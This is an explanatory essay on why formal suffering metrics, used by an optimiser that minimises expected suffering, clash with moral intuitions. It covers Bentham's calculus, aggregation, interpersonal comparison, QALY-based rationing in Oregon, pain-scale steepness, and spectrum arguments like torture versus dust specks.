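# Why formal measures of suffering conflict with moral intuitions

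## What is a measure of suffering, and what does an optimiser do with it?

A suffering metric assigns each outcome a number for how much suffering it contains. An optimiser is any agent or procedure that always picks the option with the best score on a given measure, so with a suffering metric it picks the option with the lowest number. This approach belongs to the tradition of utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever brings about the most good, which the philosopher Jeremy Bentham set out in the eighteenth century. An optimiser with a suffering metric can recommend acts that most people find abhorrent, such as putting one person through agony to spare a large crowd a minor ache. Philosophers disagree about whether to reject the measure, the practice of always choosing the best score, or the feeling of abhorrence in such cases.

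Public bodies already use similar numbers. Eckersley (2019) notes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that Britain's National Health Service values each year of life a treatment is expected to save and weights it by the quality of that life. The US Environmental Protection Agency prices a risk to life by what people would pay to avoid similar risks.

### Building the number

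Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, described a procedure for judging an act by the pleasure and pain it causes. The assessor starts with one person the act affects and values each pleasure and pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, including the later pleasures and pains that follow from the first ones. The assessor then subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure, repeats this for everyone else affected, and adds up the balances. Bentham called the number of people affected the "extent" of a pleasure or pain, and treated it as one more quantity in the calculation, alongside intensity and duration.

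A suffering metric of the kind at issue here keeps Bentham's arithmetic, drops the pleasures, and moves uncertainty to a step of its own at the end. It starts with a number for each person's suffering, where zero means none and twice the number means twice as bad. (Whether different people's suffering fits on one scale at all is a separate dispute.) Next it adds these numbers over everyone. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, writes this step for wellbeing as G = g1 + g2 + g3 and so on, one term per person, and remarks that nearly all modern utilitarians would include animals. Finally it deals with not knowing what will happen. A branch is one possible way things could turn out after a choice, with its probability. The metric multiplies the total in each branch by the branch's probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected suffering of the option:

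E(a) = Σ_b ( p(b | a) × Σ_i s(i, b) )

Here a is an option and E(a) is its expected suffering. Each b is a branch, and p(b | a) is the probability of that branch if the agent chooses a. For each option, these probabilities add up to 1. Each i is a person, and s(i, b) is how much that person suffers in branch b. The Σ marked b adds over all branches, and the Σ marked i adds over all people in the branch. An optimiser calculates E for every available option and chooses the option with the lowest value.

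Bentham did not expect anyone to do this whole calculation before every moral judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry, most later utilitarians treat the total as the standard for whether an act is right and leave open how people should decide what to do, just as golfers can hit a ball without working out the physics of its flight. They can add that people who try to calculate the total tend to get it wrong, and would often do better to follow ordinary moral rules. This defence does not help with an optimiser in the abstract sense, which chooses by the score and, in the cases that follow, calculates it correctly.

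### A worked choice

Suppose a mild headache counts as 1 unit of suffering and an hour of agony counts as 1,000. Option A makes one person suffer 1,000 units for certain. Option B carries a 10% chance that 20,000 people suffer 1 unit each, and otherwise nobody suffers. The ratio between headache and agony is an assumption, but any other finite ratio would only change the number of people needed in Option B for the same comparison.

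Option A has a single branch, with probability 1, in which the suffering adds up to 1,000:

E(A) = 1 × 1,000 = 1,000

Option B has two. In one, with probability 0.1, the suffering comes to 20,000 × 1 = 20,000. In the other, with probability 0.9, it comes to nothing:

E(B) = 0.1 × 20,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 2,000

The optimiser picks A by a wide margin. It would pick B only if the crowd had fewer than 10,000 people or the chance of the headaches fell below 5%.

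Yet B has a nine in ten chance of causing no suffering, and otherwise nobody gets anything worse than a headache, whereas A certainly puts somebody through agony. B can also never produce 2,000 units of suffering, since it leads to either 20,000 units or none. The 2,000 is an average, roughly the suffering B would cause per choice over a long run of such choices.

### Why the optimiser picks the agony

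The formula produces this result because it allows unlimited trade-offs and does not account for who bears the harm or how the harm comes about.

Because the measure adds up harms to different people, enough small harms can outweigh any great one. If the person in option A suffers N units, however large N is, the optimiser will still choose A once option B has more than 10 × N people. Philosophers call the view that harms can always be added in this way full aggregation. Giving extra weight to the worst off does not remove the problem. Broome describes a modification, popular among welfare economists, that transforms each person's wellbeing before adding it, so that a unit counts for more the worse off the person is. Squaring each person's suffering has that effect. Option A then scores 1,000,000 and option B still scores 2,000, so the optimiser picks B and spares the one person. But each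 small harm still counts as 1, because 1 squared is 1, so the optimiser chooses A again once B has more than 10 million people.

The sum counts every person's suffering in the same way, so exchanging one victim for another doesn't change the total. This equality is much of the measure's appeal. Bentham's slogan, "Each to count for one and none for more than one", put peasants level with lords. But equal counting also makes the spread of the harm irrelevant, so 1,000 units in one person equal 1 unit in each of a thousand people. The political philosopher John Rawls objected that this treats a society as if it were one person. Someone may sensibly accept pain today for a greater benefit to themselves next year, but the victim in option A gets nothing from other people being spared headaches.

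The economist John Harsanyi had an answer to this kind of complaint, which Broome considers a real but inconclusive argument for adding. Harsanyi argued that a rational person choosing between societies, without knowing who in them they would be, would take the one with the best average prospect. When the number of people is the same, that society also has the best total. In the example, which involves 20,001 people, option A gives each person a 1 in 20,001 chance of the agony, and option B gives each just under a 10% chance of a headache. Described this way, A looks much less monstrous. But the answer assumes that the quantity a rational gambler maximises is the same as how well a life goes, which Harsanyi's critics dispute.

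The formula leaves out how the harm comes about, because it has terms for people and branches but none for acts. The agony in option A could be a disease that the optimiser fails to prevent or a torture that it carries out, and the entry is 1,000 either way. Bernard Williams made this omission a central charge against utilitarianism in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973). In his best-known example, Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. One death is fewer than twenty, so for a utilitarian Jim should obviously shoot. Williams allowed that shooting might be right, but he objected to calling it obvious and to leaving out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do.

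### With and without happiness

The classical utilitarians Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick counted happiness as well as suffering, and judged an act by the total good minus the total bad. Negative utilitarianism is the view that we should minimise total suffering and that happiness cannot make up for it. Knutsson and Vinding, who defend giving suffering priority, state a strict version on which the right acts are exactly those that lead to no more total negative wellbeing than any available alternative would. They distinguish this from "weak" negative views, on which happiness counts for something but reducing suffering generally comes first.

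Classical and negative utilitarianism agree about options A and B as they stand, because neither option contains any happiness. Now suppose that in B's lucky branch each of the 20,000 people gains 1 unit of happiness. The expected happiness is 0.9 × 20,000 = 18,000 units, so B scores plus 16,000 on the classical measure, against minus 1,000 for A. A classical optimiser therefore switches to B, while a negative utilitarian one stays with A. Counting happiness changes the classical verdict here but leaves the three properties intact, since a classical optimiser would still put one person through agony for enough small pleasures.

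The strict definition refers to an act's results and doesn't mention probabilities. Read literally, it would make B the right choice whenever the lucky branch occurs, which is nine times in ten, even though nobody could have known the outcome beforehand. Utilitarians disagree about whether actual or expected results determine what is right. An optimiser has to choose before the result is known, so it needs to use expected results.

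### What a moral intuition is

In a case called Transplant, a surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs and a sixth, in hospital for routine tests, whose organs would save them all. The surgeon could kill the sixth patient without anyone finding out. Classical utilitarianism implies that the surgeon should do so, because five lives outweigh one. "Most people find this result abominable", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

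That reaction is a moral intuition. In *Intuitionism in Ethics*, Bedke describes an intuition as a state in which something seems true, much as a stick half under water looks bent. Like the stick's appearance, an intuition can be misleading. It also differs from a belief, because the stick still looks bent to people who know it is straight, and a convinced utilitarian may still feel that the surgeon must not operate. Intuitions are also different from hunches and guesses. They provide defeasible support, meaning that a person to whom something seems true has some reason to believe it until a stronger reason against it turns up. W. D. Ross, a critic of utilitarianism, went further and treated the moral convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, just as observations are the data of science.

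Some utilitarians reply that Transplant is so far from normal life that nobody should trust their reaction to it. It is harder for them to dismiss intuitions in general. Bedke's sample list of intuitions includes cases about runaway trolleys and drowning children, but also the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. People accept that principle because it seems true, and they accept for the same reason that more suffering is worse than less, or that one person's pain counts as much as another's. Intuitions like these support the measure, so when it conflicts with intuition, the conflict is largely between intuitions about principles and intuitions about cases.

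### Better outcomes and permitted acts

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse, not of which acts are permitted. The formula belongs to axiology because it ranks options by expected suffering and contains no instruction to choose the top one. Greaves and Ord (2017) point out in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* that someone who thinks an outcome's value is the total of everyone's wellbeing may maximise that value, settle for any outcome that is good enough, or maximise only within limits on what one may do to people.

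In the worked choice, an agent who accepts anything below 3,000 expected units may take either option. A constraint is a moral rule against doing certain things to people even when doing them would make the outcome better. An agent under a constraint against torture must take B if A would require torturing somebody. Both agents can agree with the optimiser that A is the better outcome.

Someone can coherently judge one outcome better and still think it right to choose the other. In Williams's example, a person who thinks the world is better when more people keep their promises can still hold that X should keep his own promise, even if doing so will lead several others to break theirs. Similarly, Knutsson and Vinding say that a view on which nothing has positive value does not imply that anyone may destroy anything.

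So an abhorrent recommendation might come from the ranking or from the rule that one must always bring about the best outcome. One way to tell which is to imagine that the weather, not an agent, causes both A and B, and ask which a decent bystander should hope for. Anyone who still hopes for B thinks the ranking itself is wrong, and no rule about what agents may do would resolve that objection.

### Transitivity and completeness

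Anyone who measures suffering by a single number accepts that the ranking of outcomes is transitive and complete. Transitivity means that when A is better than B, A is also better than everything that B is better than. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, gives the example that hot coffee is better than lukewarm and lukewarm is better than none, so hot is better than none. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. The ranking has both features because "larger than" is transitive and, of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

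Other ways of combining people's interests can break transitivity. In Muñoz's example, Alan ranks apples over bananas over cherries, Betty ranks bananas over cherries over apples, and Chico ranks cherries over apples over bananas. If one snack is better than another when most of the three prefer it, then apples beat bananas, bananas beat cherries, and cherries beat apples. An optimiser using that ranking has no best option to pick, because every snack is worse than some other. Muñoz uses the example to show that fixed values for each person are not enough for transitivity, which also depends on how the values are combined. Adding them is one way to guarantee it. He does not recommend majority rule, which ignores how strongly people prefer things.

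An individual's judgements can also form a cycle. When the philosopher Larry Temkin was considering fireplaces for his house, he preferred a basic one at $800 to none, and a better one at $1,100 to the basic one, yet he thought $1,100 was too much to pay for any fireplace. Comfort outweighed the small difference in cost at each step, but not the total. Giving up transitivity to accommodate such judgements has drawbacks and may not help much. According to *Population paradoxes without transitivity*, the impossibility results about ranking populations of different sizes do not depend on transitivity, and similar paradoxes arise for theories that skip the ranking and directly specify what one ought to do.

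Some philosophers also doubt completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be ranked. Williams complains that a utilitarian will have something to say even about the difference between "massacring seven million, and massacring seven million and one". He took seriously the view that some situations are so monstrous that it is insane to expect moral reasoning to give an answer in them. Some consequentialists also accept that certain values have no common measure. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy for incomplete rankings but leave them out of their analysis because they complicate it. The formula cannot return the answer "neither is better, and they are not equal", because it gives one figure for the agony and another for the headaches, and one of the two is lower.

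## Can different people's suffering be placed on one scale?

The example above used invented figures of 1 unit for a mild headache and 1,000 for an hour of agony. A metric used in practice usually gets its numbers from people's own reports. Whether it makes sense to add those reports together depends on what kind of scale they form and on whether one person's 5 means the same as another's.

### What the numbers must mean before anyone adds them

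In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order is meaningful. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, the gaps are meaningful too, but zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. On a ratio scale, such as weight, zero means none, so "twice as much" makes sense.

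Suppose an optimiser can spare either four people a pain that each rates 3 out of 10, or one person a pain rated 9. If it adds the ratings, it gets 12 against 9 and spares the four. But if the ratings are only ordinal, relabelling the 9 as 13 would preserve their order and make the optimiser spare the one person instead. Adding ordinal ratings therefore gives no meaningful verdict here, because the result depends on the choice of labels.

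Now suppose the ratings track how bad the pains are, but each extra point doubles the badness. A pain rated 3 counts as 2³ = 8 and a pain rated 9 as 2⁹ = 512. The four milder pains add up to 32, while the severe pain is as bad as 64 milder ones. Each person would rank the pains in the same order on either reading, so we can't tell from the order which reading is right.

Totals can sometimes be compared even if the scale has no true zero. If both options include the same five people, adding 5 to everyone's score raises the totals from 12 and 9 to 37 and 34, and the gap is still 3. The shift matters only when the options contain different numbers of people, because each extra person adds an extra 5. But every sum across people needs a common unit. If one patient's points are larger than another's, adding them is like adding miles to kilometres.

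### Whose pain is worse?

Economists have long doubted that different people's feelings can be measured in a common unit. The Victorian economist W. S. Jevons saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another (quoted in Narens and Luce, 1983). In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins argued that if two people each insist that they get more satisfaction than the other from the same income, no observation can settle the matter. He accepted that people make such comparisons all the time, but argued that they rest on an ethical assumption and not on science. Most economists have sided with him since, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

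Binmore (2009) thinks in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that rational ethics would have little or no content if Robbins were right that nobody can compare people's utilities. A nurse with one dose of morphine would have no better reason to give it to a patient with a crushed leg than to one with a bruise. The nurse would point to the injuries and the screaming. Robbins could answer that this assumes similar bodies feel similar things, but the belief that other people feel anything at all rests on the same assumption. The assumption supports rough comparisons between very unequal pains, but not numerical measurements.

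Harsanyi, the economist who defended adding up welfare from behind a veil of ignorance, tried to compare different people's suffering by having an observer imagine being each of them. The observer imagines being Ann, with her migraine and also her body, upbringing and temperament, then being Bob, with his broken wrist and everything else about him, and decides which they would rather be. Choices between gambles then measure how much worse one person's pain is than the other's. If the observer is indifferent between being Ann for certain and a 50% chance of being Bob (with no pain otherwise), Ann's pain is half as bad as Bob's. Harsanyi expected well-informed observers to agree, because he thought that the same psychological laws govern everyone and that differences in taste come from causes the observer has already imagined taking on.

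Critics doubt that observers would agree. Two observers could imagine the migraine accurately and still differ over how much they would mind it, and the result would then depend partly on the observer. An observer who sets aside all personal tastes to avoid this may have no basis left for a preference.

Other methods fix the unit by rule. The simplest gives everyone's painless state a 0 and everyone's worst possible experience a 100. This prevents people from gaining influence by claiming to be unusually sensitive. But a person whose worst experience is a sprained ankle gets the same 100 for it as someone else gets for severe burns. Equalising the spread of each person's scores instead of the endpoints has the same defect, because it assumes that everyone's experiences vary equally.

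Francis Edgeworth, a nineteenth-century utilitarian economist, wanted to use the smallest difference a person can notice as the unit of measurement. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* argues that these thresholds can make comparisons between people meaningful, but that this does not prove anyone should base comparisons on them. One reason not to is that a person who can distinguish forty grades of pain would count for twice as much as a person who can distinguish twenty, even if their worst pains feel the same.

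### A monster that suffers

Even if someone found the true unit for comparing people's suffering, there would be another problem. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that always gains far more happiness from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. A utilitarian would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it.

A metric that counts only suffering leaves out the utility monster's pleasures, but it faces a similar problem. Suppose a being suffers a million times as much as a human from any given harm. If a human's mild headache scores 1 unit, this being's scores 1,000,000. An optimiser minimising total suffering would put 999 people through an hour of agony, at 1,000 units each (999,000 in total), to prevent that headache.

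Giving the suffering monster's headache priority is less outrageous than it sounds, because the headache is by hypothesis a thousand times worse than an hour of human agony, and many people think whoever suffers most should be helped first. The suffering monster also needs no more help once its pain ends, whereas Nozick's utility monster can always benefit from more resources. And as Derek Parfit replied to Nozick, nobody can imagine the inner life of such a creature. People who recoil from helping it may be picturing a human complaining about an ordinary headache.

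On a scale with no upper limit, a sensitive enough being could suffer so much that its pain outweighed any harm to everyone else. Capping everyone's worst experience at 100 prevents this, but if a being really can feel pain a million times worse than our worst, the cap counts the two as equal. Anyone designing a metric has to either risk that error or let such a being dominate the total, in which case people could also make their own suffering count for more by exaggerating it.

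### How health economists get their numbers

Health economists mostly choose the cap. Their standard unit, which Britain's National Health Service uses, is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). It weights each year of life by its quality, with full health at 1 and death at 0, so ten years at 0.7 make 7 QALYs. Economists stipulate that a year of full health counts as 1 for everybody, which lets them compare people without measuring what each person feels. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which the World Health Organization uses, measures losses instead. It adds the years people lose by dying early to a weighted count of the years they live in ill health. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

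Researchers get the weights by surveying people. The US Office of Technology Assessment, a former research agency of Congress, described the main methods in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992). With a rating scale, people place a condition between death and perfect health. This method is the most common because it is the easiest. In a time trade-off, people say how many years of life they would give up to be healthy. Someone who finds seven healthy years as good as ten with the condition gives it a weight of 0.7. In a standard gamble, people choose between living with the condition and taking a risk, typically of death, for a chance of full health.

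In a person trade-off, respondents compare outcomes for other people, for example by judging how many lives saved would be as good as curing 100 patients. Researchers used this method to set the weights for the first global DALY estimates in the 1990s. For later rounds, they asked members of the public which of two described people was healthier, and derived the weights statistically from the answers.

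The methods for weighting health conditions give conflicting results. *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) describes a person who rates a condition halfway between death and health, which gives it a weight of 0.5 on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. The same person would rather save 25 lives than cure 100 people of the condition, which implies a weight of at least 0.75.

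The questions also limit how much suffering a measure can record. *Valuing Health Outcomes* (2016) notes that the Quality of Well-Being Scale is one of four general measures in wide use. It starts each person at 1 and subtracts a weight for their worst symptom and for limits on moving about, physical activity and social life. In the version the Office of Technology Assessment printed, based on interviews with 866 San Diego residents in the 1970s, the weight is 0.367 for burns over large areas of the body, 0.244 for a headache and 0.101 for wearing glasses. A single entry of 0.299 covers pain, stiffness, weakness and numbness almost anywhere in the body, so a stiff neck scores the same as crushing chest pain. The lowest score a living person can get is 1 − 0.407 − 0.090 − 0.077 − 0.106 = 0.32, for someone in hospital who keeps losing consciousness and cannot look after themselves. Death scores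 0, so the scale cannot rate any agony as worse than death, or even close to it.

### Oregon's list

In 1987 Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died that year amid heavy publicity. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) describes how the state then decided to insure everyone below the poverty line and to pay for it by ending coverage of the least valuable treatments.

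A commission of eleven people had to work out which treatments those were. In early 1990 a telephone survey asked 1,001 residents to rate 23 symptoms and six limits on daily life from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The commission, which had adapted the Quality of Well-Being Scale, used the answers to rank about 1,600 pairs of a condition and a treatment. Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, explains the formula, which amounts to:

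score = cost ÷ ((Q_with − Q_without) × years the effect lasts)

Q_with is the patient's expected quality of life with the treatment, averaged over the possible outcomes as expected suffering is, and Q_without is the same figure without the treatment. The score is the cost of one QALY in dollars, and treatments with the lowest scores went to the top of the list. The state would pay for treatments from the top down until the money ran out.

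Surgery for appendicitis scored 122. A trivial treatment can get the same score, as some invented figures show. An operation that costs $6,100 and gives fifty healthy years to someone who would otherwise die scores 6,100 ÷ 50 = 122. A $39 tooth cap that improves the patient's life by 0.08 for four years scores 39 ÷ (0.08 × 4), which is also about 122.

Baron and Ubel report that the first list placed caps for exposed tooth pulp in about the same part of the ranking as surgery for appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, either of which can kill. Retellings often go further and say that it ranked tooth caps above life-saving surgery. The physician David Eddy, whose 1991 analysis Baker summarises, pointed out that critics were overlooking cost. One operation for ectopic pregnancy cost as much as capping 105 broken teeth, so the operation should have been compared with treating 105 dental patients.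 Whether the commission measured toothaches properly is a separate question from whether 105 of them can ever be as bad as one death.

Accounts differ on why the list failed. *Priority setting in health care* blames a public outcry. But DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, say in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the results conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not. The commissioners objected, for example, that treatment for teeth misaligned by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious illnesses. Baron and Ubel add that the commission never sent the list to the legislature. Much of the public anger was about rationing itself. The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991) attacked the plan for limiting care for poor mothers and children while exempting elderly, blind and disabled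 recipients.

The commission dropped the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories. Those that prevent death and restore full health came first, maternity care second, and treatments that achieve little or nothing last. It ranked treatments within each category by effectiveness and cost, and then the commissioners moved items by hand. In 1992 the federal government rejected this version too. HHS's *Medicaid* (1992), the health department's explanation, gives discrimination against disabled people as the main reason. Officials worried that the survey had let the public's prejudices about disability into the ranking. Their legal objection raised the problem of comparing different people's lives, since many respondents had rated conditions they had never lived with. Oregon removed the survey results and won approval in 1993. According to Bodenheimer, about 85% of the items barely moved.

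A later version, from 2006, scores suffering directly from 0 to 5 and adds that score to another, from 0 to 10, for the loss of healthy years. Somebody therefore had to decide that the worst suffering counts half as much as the greatest loss of healthy life.

Oregon's 1990 list was a flawed test of cost-effectiveness. In *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996) compared it with published cost-effectiveness estimates and found almost no relationship (a rank correlation of −0.08). The correlation was +0.39 for the revised 1991 list, which used categories and hand adjustments. So bad data probably explain some of the odd rankings.

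Distorted ratings may explain more. Baron and Ubel cite an earlier survey about a harmless cyst on the hand that aches about once a month until the patient takes an aspirin. On average, people rated life with the cyst at 92 out of 100, where 0 was as bad as death. Taken literally, this rating implies that curing thirteen such cysts does more good than saving a life.

A third explanation is that people reject what their own ratings imply. *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996) asked economics students to rate three health conditions, then to choose between groups of patients who, by each student's own ratings, were equally worth treating. The students' choices put 10 to 100,000 times more value on treating the severely ill than their ratings had implied. The choices were also inconsistent with each other, and a treatment could come out ten times as valuable as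 another in one comparison and a hundred times as valuable in the next.

### How steep is pain?

Ordinary ratings would produce those gaps if they compressed severe suffering into too few points. In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that the most intense pains and pleasures people can feel are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In their pilot survey of 97 adults, over half said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A scale from 0 to 10 has little room for a doubling at the top. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect that the points may be roughly evenly spaced at the lower end but each cover a much wider range of intensity near 10.

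The choice of scale changes which diseases look important. The Qualia Research Institute's *Quantifying the Global Burden of Extreme Pain from Cluster Headaches* estimates that patients worldwide spend about 74,200 person-years each year in pain from these headaches, which many of them rate at 10 out of 10. That total includes 46,200 person-years at 7 or above, of which 13,600 are at 9 or above. Suppose the typical rating is 5 for pain below 7, 8 for pain from 7 up to 9, and 9.5 for pain at 9 or above. The worst band then makes up about a quarter of the total burden on a linear scale, but about half if each extra point doubles the badness.

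A popular argument that suffering rises steeply with pain ratings relies on Weber's law, the finding that the smallest change people notice in a stimulus is proportional to the stimulus's size. *Near-instantly aborting the worst pain imaginable* concludes from this law that pain ratings are logarithmic, with a 9.7 orders of magnitude worse than a 4.85. The argument is weaker than it looks because Weber's law relates a physical stimulus, such as a weight in the hand, to what a person can detect, while the argument needs a law relating felt pain to the number the person reports.

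Some laboratory evidence suggests otherwise. In 1983 Donald Price and colleagues applied heat to people's forearms and had them mark their pain on a plain line. The marks predicted the ratios people gave when they compared pairs of temperatures directly, which suggests that a mark twice as far along meant roughly twice the pain. But brief heat of up to 51°C hurts far less than a cluster headache, so the relationship could still change for extreme pain.

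The evidence in favour also has gaps. Ninety-seven people's memories of their two worst pains are not enough to establish the shape of a whole scale. The students might have been giving priority to the severely ill, however intense the pain, and a metric that counted this priority as extra pain would overstate the pain.

The result of the four-against-one case is easy to reverse, because the pain rated 9 outweighs the four rated 3 if each point makes a pain more than 26% worse. How many pains rated 3 it is as bad as is far less certain: about 11 if each point multiplies the badness by 1.5, 64 if each point doubles it, and 729 if each point triples it.

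## Can enough small harms outweigh one terrible harm?

Philosophers have tested full aggregation, the view that harms to different people can always be added, with cases involving enormous numbers of people and very unequal harms.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagined an accident at a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment in the transmitter room has fallen on a worker, Jones, and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him now by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, or wait an hour until the match ends. Scanlon held that they should free him now, however many people are watching. An optimiser that counts the viewers' annoyance as suffering would leave him there if the audience were large enough. If Jones's hour of shocks counts as 1,000 units of suffering and each viewer's lost fifteen minutes as a hundredth of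 a unit, the optimiser makes him wait once the audience passes 100,000.

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) weighs headaches against a death. A vast number of people have fairly minor headaches that will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. Norcross defends the claim, which he calls "life for headaches", that some finite number of headaches would make the killing permissible. His argument is for consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone. Other people can agree that the headaches are the worse outcome and still think it wrong to kill someone to prevent them.

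In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, asked his blog's readers to choose between fifty years of torture for one person and a barely noticeable dust speck in the eye for each of 3^^^3 people. That number is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion 3s. Yudkowsky ruled out indirect effects such as car crashes and chose the torture.

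### From a death to a headache in small steps

A consequentialist who wants to protect the innocent person can appeal to the principle that any number of fairly minor headaches is less bad than one premature death. Norcross calls this principle Less. He begins his attack on it with a stronger principle, Less′, which is roughly that anything worse than a headache is worse than any number of headaches. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, so Less′ implies that one sprain is worse than billions of headaches. Hardly anyone would accept that. So enough headaches can outweigh some harms that are worse than a single headache.

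The same reasoning works further up. A broken ankle is worse than a sprain, but a great many sprains are worse than one broken ankle. Norcross thinks this continues all the way to some kind of mutilation that, if enough people suffered it, would be worse than one death. He then puts the steps in order from the top:

1. One death is better than some number of mutilations.
2. Those mutilations are better than some number of a slightly lesser harm.
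3. After more steps like this, some number of broken ankles is better than some number of mild sprains.
4. Those sprains are better than some number of mild headaches.

If "better than" is transitive, one death is better than that many headaches, and Less is false. Philosophers call this a spectrum argument. The support for its links is continuity, the premise that for every harm, some lesser harm would outweigh it if there were enough instances.

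In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) uses much finer steps. Boiling one person in water at 200 degrees is torture. Putting a hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees is worse, and putting 10,000 people in water at 199.98 degrees is worse again. If 110 degrees is merely uncomfortable, the series reaches that temperature after 9,000 steps, with 10^18,000 people in the water, which is still far fewer than 3^^^3.

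People who find the conclusion incredible can conclude that one of the argument's premises is false. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they should instead give up their judgment about the case. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that covers a hundred cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so an apparent counterexample is weak evidence against a principle. But the principles rest on intuition too, as Paul Gowder pointed out to Yudkowsky, who discusses the point in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*. And in a long chain of steps, a principle that is wrong about only one step is enough to produce a false conclusion.

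### Speed limits

Norcross also argues that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many American lives each year. It would also inconvenience a great many people, and most people don't think the country is obliged to adopt it. Anyone who thinks the country is obliged to must say the same about a limit of 40, or 30, or a ban on private cars.

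Norcross considers eight differences that might make the speed limit acceptable and the killing not. One is that nobody can identify the victims of faster roads, but a governor who bombs a ruined city to kill its few unknown survivors does no less wrong than one who first writes down their names. Another is that drivers choose the risk, but some of the dead are children, and others die from the extra air pollution without going near a car. A third is that the deaths are not quite certain, but few people would feel better about killing the innocent person if there were a one in a thousand chance that the gun was empty.

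A more obvious difference is that a government that allows fast driving lets people die but doesn't kill them. Norcross replies that if killing one person is as bad as letting, say, a hundred die, then preventing proportionately more headaches would justify the killing. The distinction rules out killing to prevent headaches only if killing one person is worse than letting any number die. In that case it would be worse to kill one person than to let all of humanity die, including that person.

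He also describes a case without killing. Fred has the only cure for an outbreak of headaches in a nearby town. On his way to the last train that would get him there in time, he passes a baby drowning in a pond. Letting the baby drown to cure the headaches seems about as bad as killing somebody to cure them.

Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, calls the analogy with speed limits dubious. Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, Lives and Value*, thinks that if respect for adults' choices justified fast roads, it would not be outrageous to require that children travel in the least dangerous way possible. Most road users also get some convenience in return for a small risk, while Fred's baby gets nothing. Norcross can point to the pollution victims, who may get nothing either, but people who tolerate fast roads may never have thought about those victims. The comparison shows that people live with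 policies that trade a few lives for many small benefits, but it is weaker evidence that they would approve of the trade if they saw it clearly.

### Breaking a link

To keep both Less and transitivity, one has to find a step in the chain that fails. Norcross thinks the step involving death is the most likely to fail, because death takes everything a person has. But if that step fails, one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

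Dorsey bases the break on an account of what makes a life go well, which gives priority to a person's global projects, the plans and relationships that shape all or much of a life. In his view, a harm that ruins such a project is worse than any number of harms that don't. Since death ruins all of these projects and a mild headache ruins none, no number of headaches is as bad as the loss of a good life. Because Dorsey gives priority to projects rather than length of life, he avoids saying that one extra second of life is worth more than seeing the Northern Lights.

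*Still Lives for Headaches* (Schönherr, 2017) tests Dorsey's view with harms close to the line between those that interfere with a person's most important plans and those that don't. Bob's great project is to become a trombonist. Ann can either give Bob headaches triggered by trombone noise, which would lead him to take up his second choice, the flute, or give everyone in the world headaches that stop just short of interfering with their most important plans. On Dorsey's view, she should protect Bob's project, but Schönherr finds it overwhelmingly plausible that she should spare everyone else.

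If instead only the loss of all one's projects has this priority, Ann would have to make billions of people give up nearly everything they care about to prevent one person from losing everything. Projects also range from the most important to the trivial in small steps, so Norcross's argument applies to them too.

Other critics put the break in pain itself. Several did so in response to Bentham's Bulldog, who answered them in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2026). Avi Parrack compared the argument to repeatedly warming a thimble of water very slightly and adding 100,000 times as many molecules. Each step seems to leave more water, but eventually the water boils away. Raph suggested that the break comes where a pain becomes unbearable and the sufferer would do anything to stop it.

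Bentham's Bulldog replied that a small change in temperature can set off a physical process such as boiling, but that nothing similar could make a tiny difference in pain enormously important. Whether a pain is bearable might also depend on something trivial, like the colour of the light in the room. Changing the light could then matter more than sparing any number of people a pain that is just barely bearable. This example is less damaging than it looks, because if the light makes someone's pain unbearable, it has changed what that person goes through, and the change may be large.

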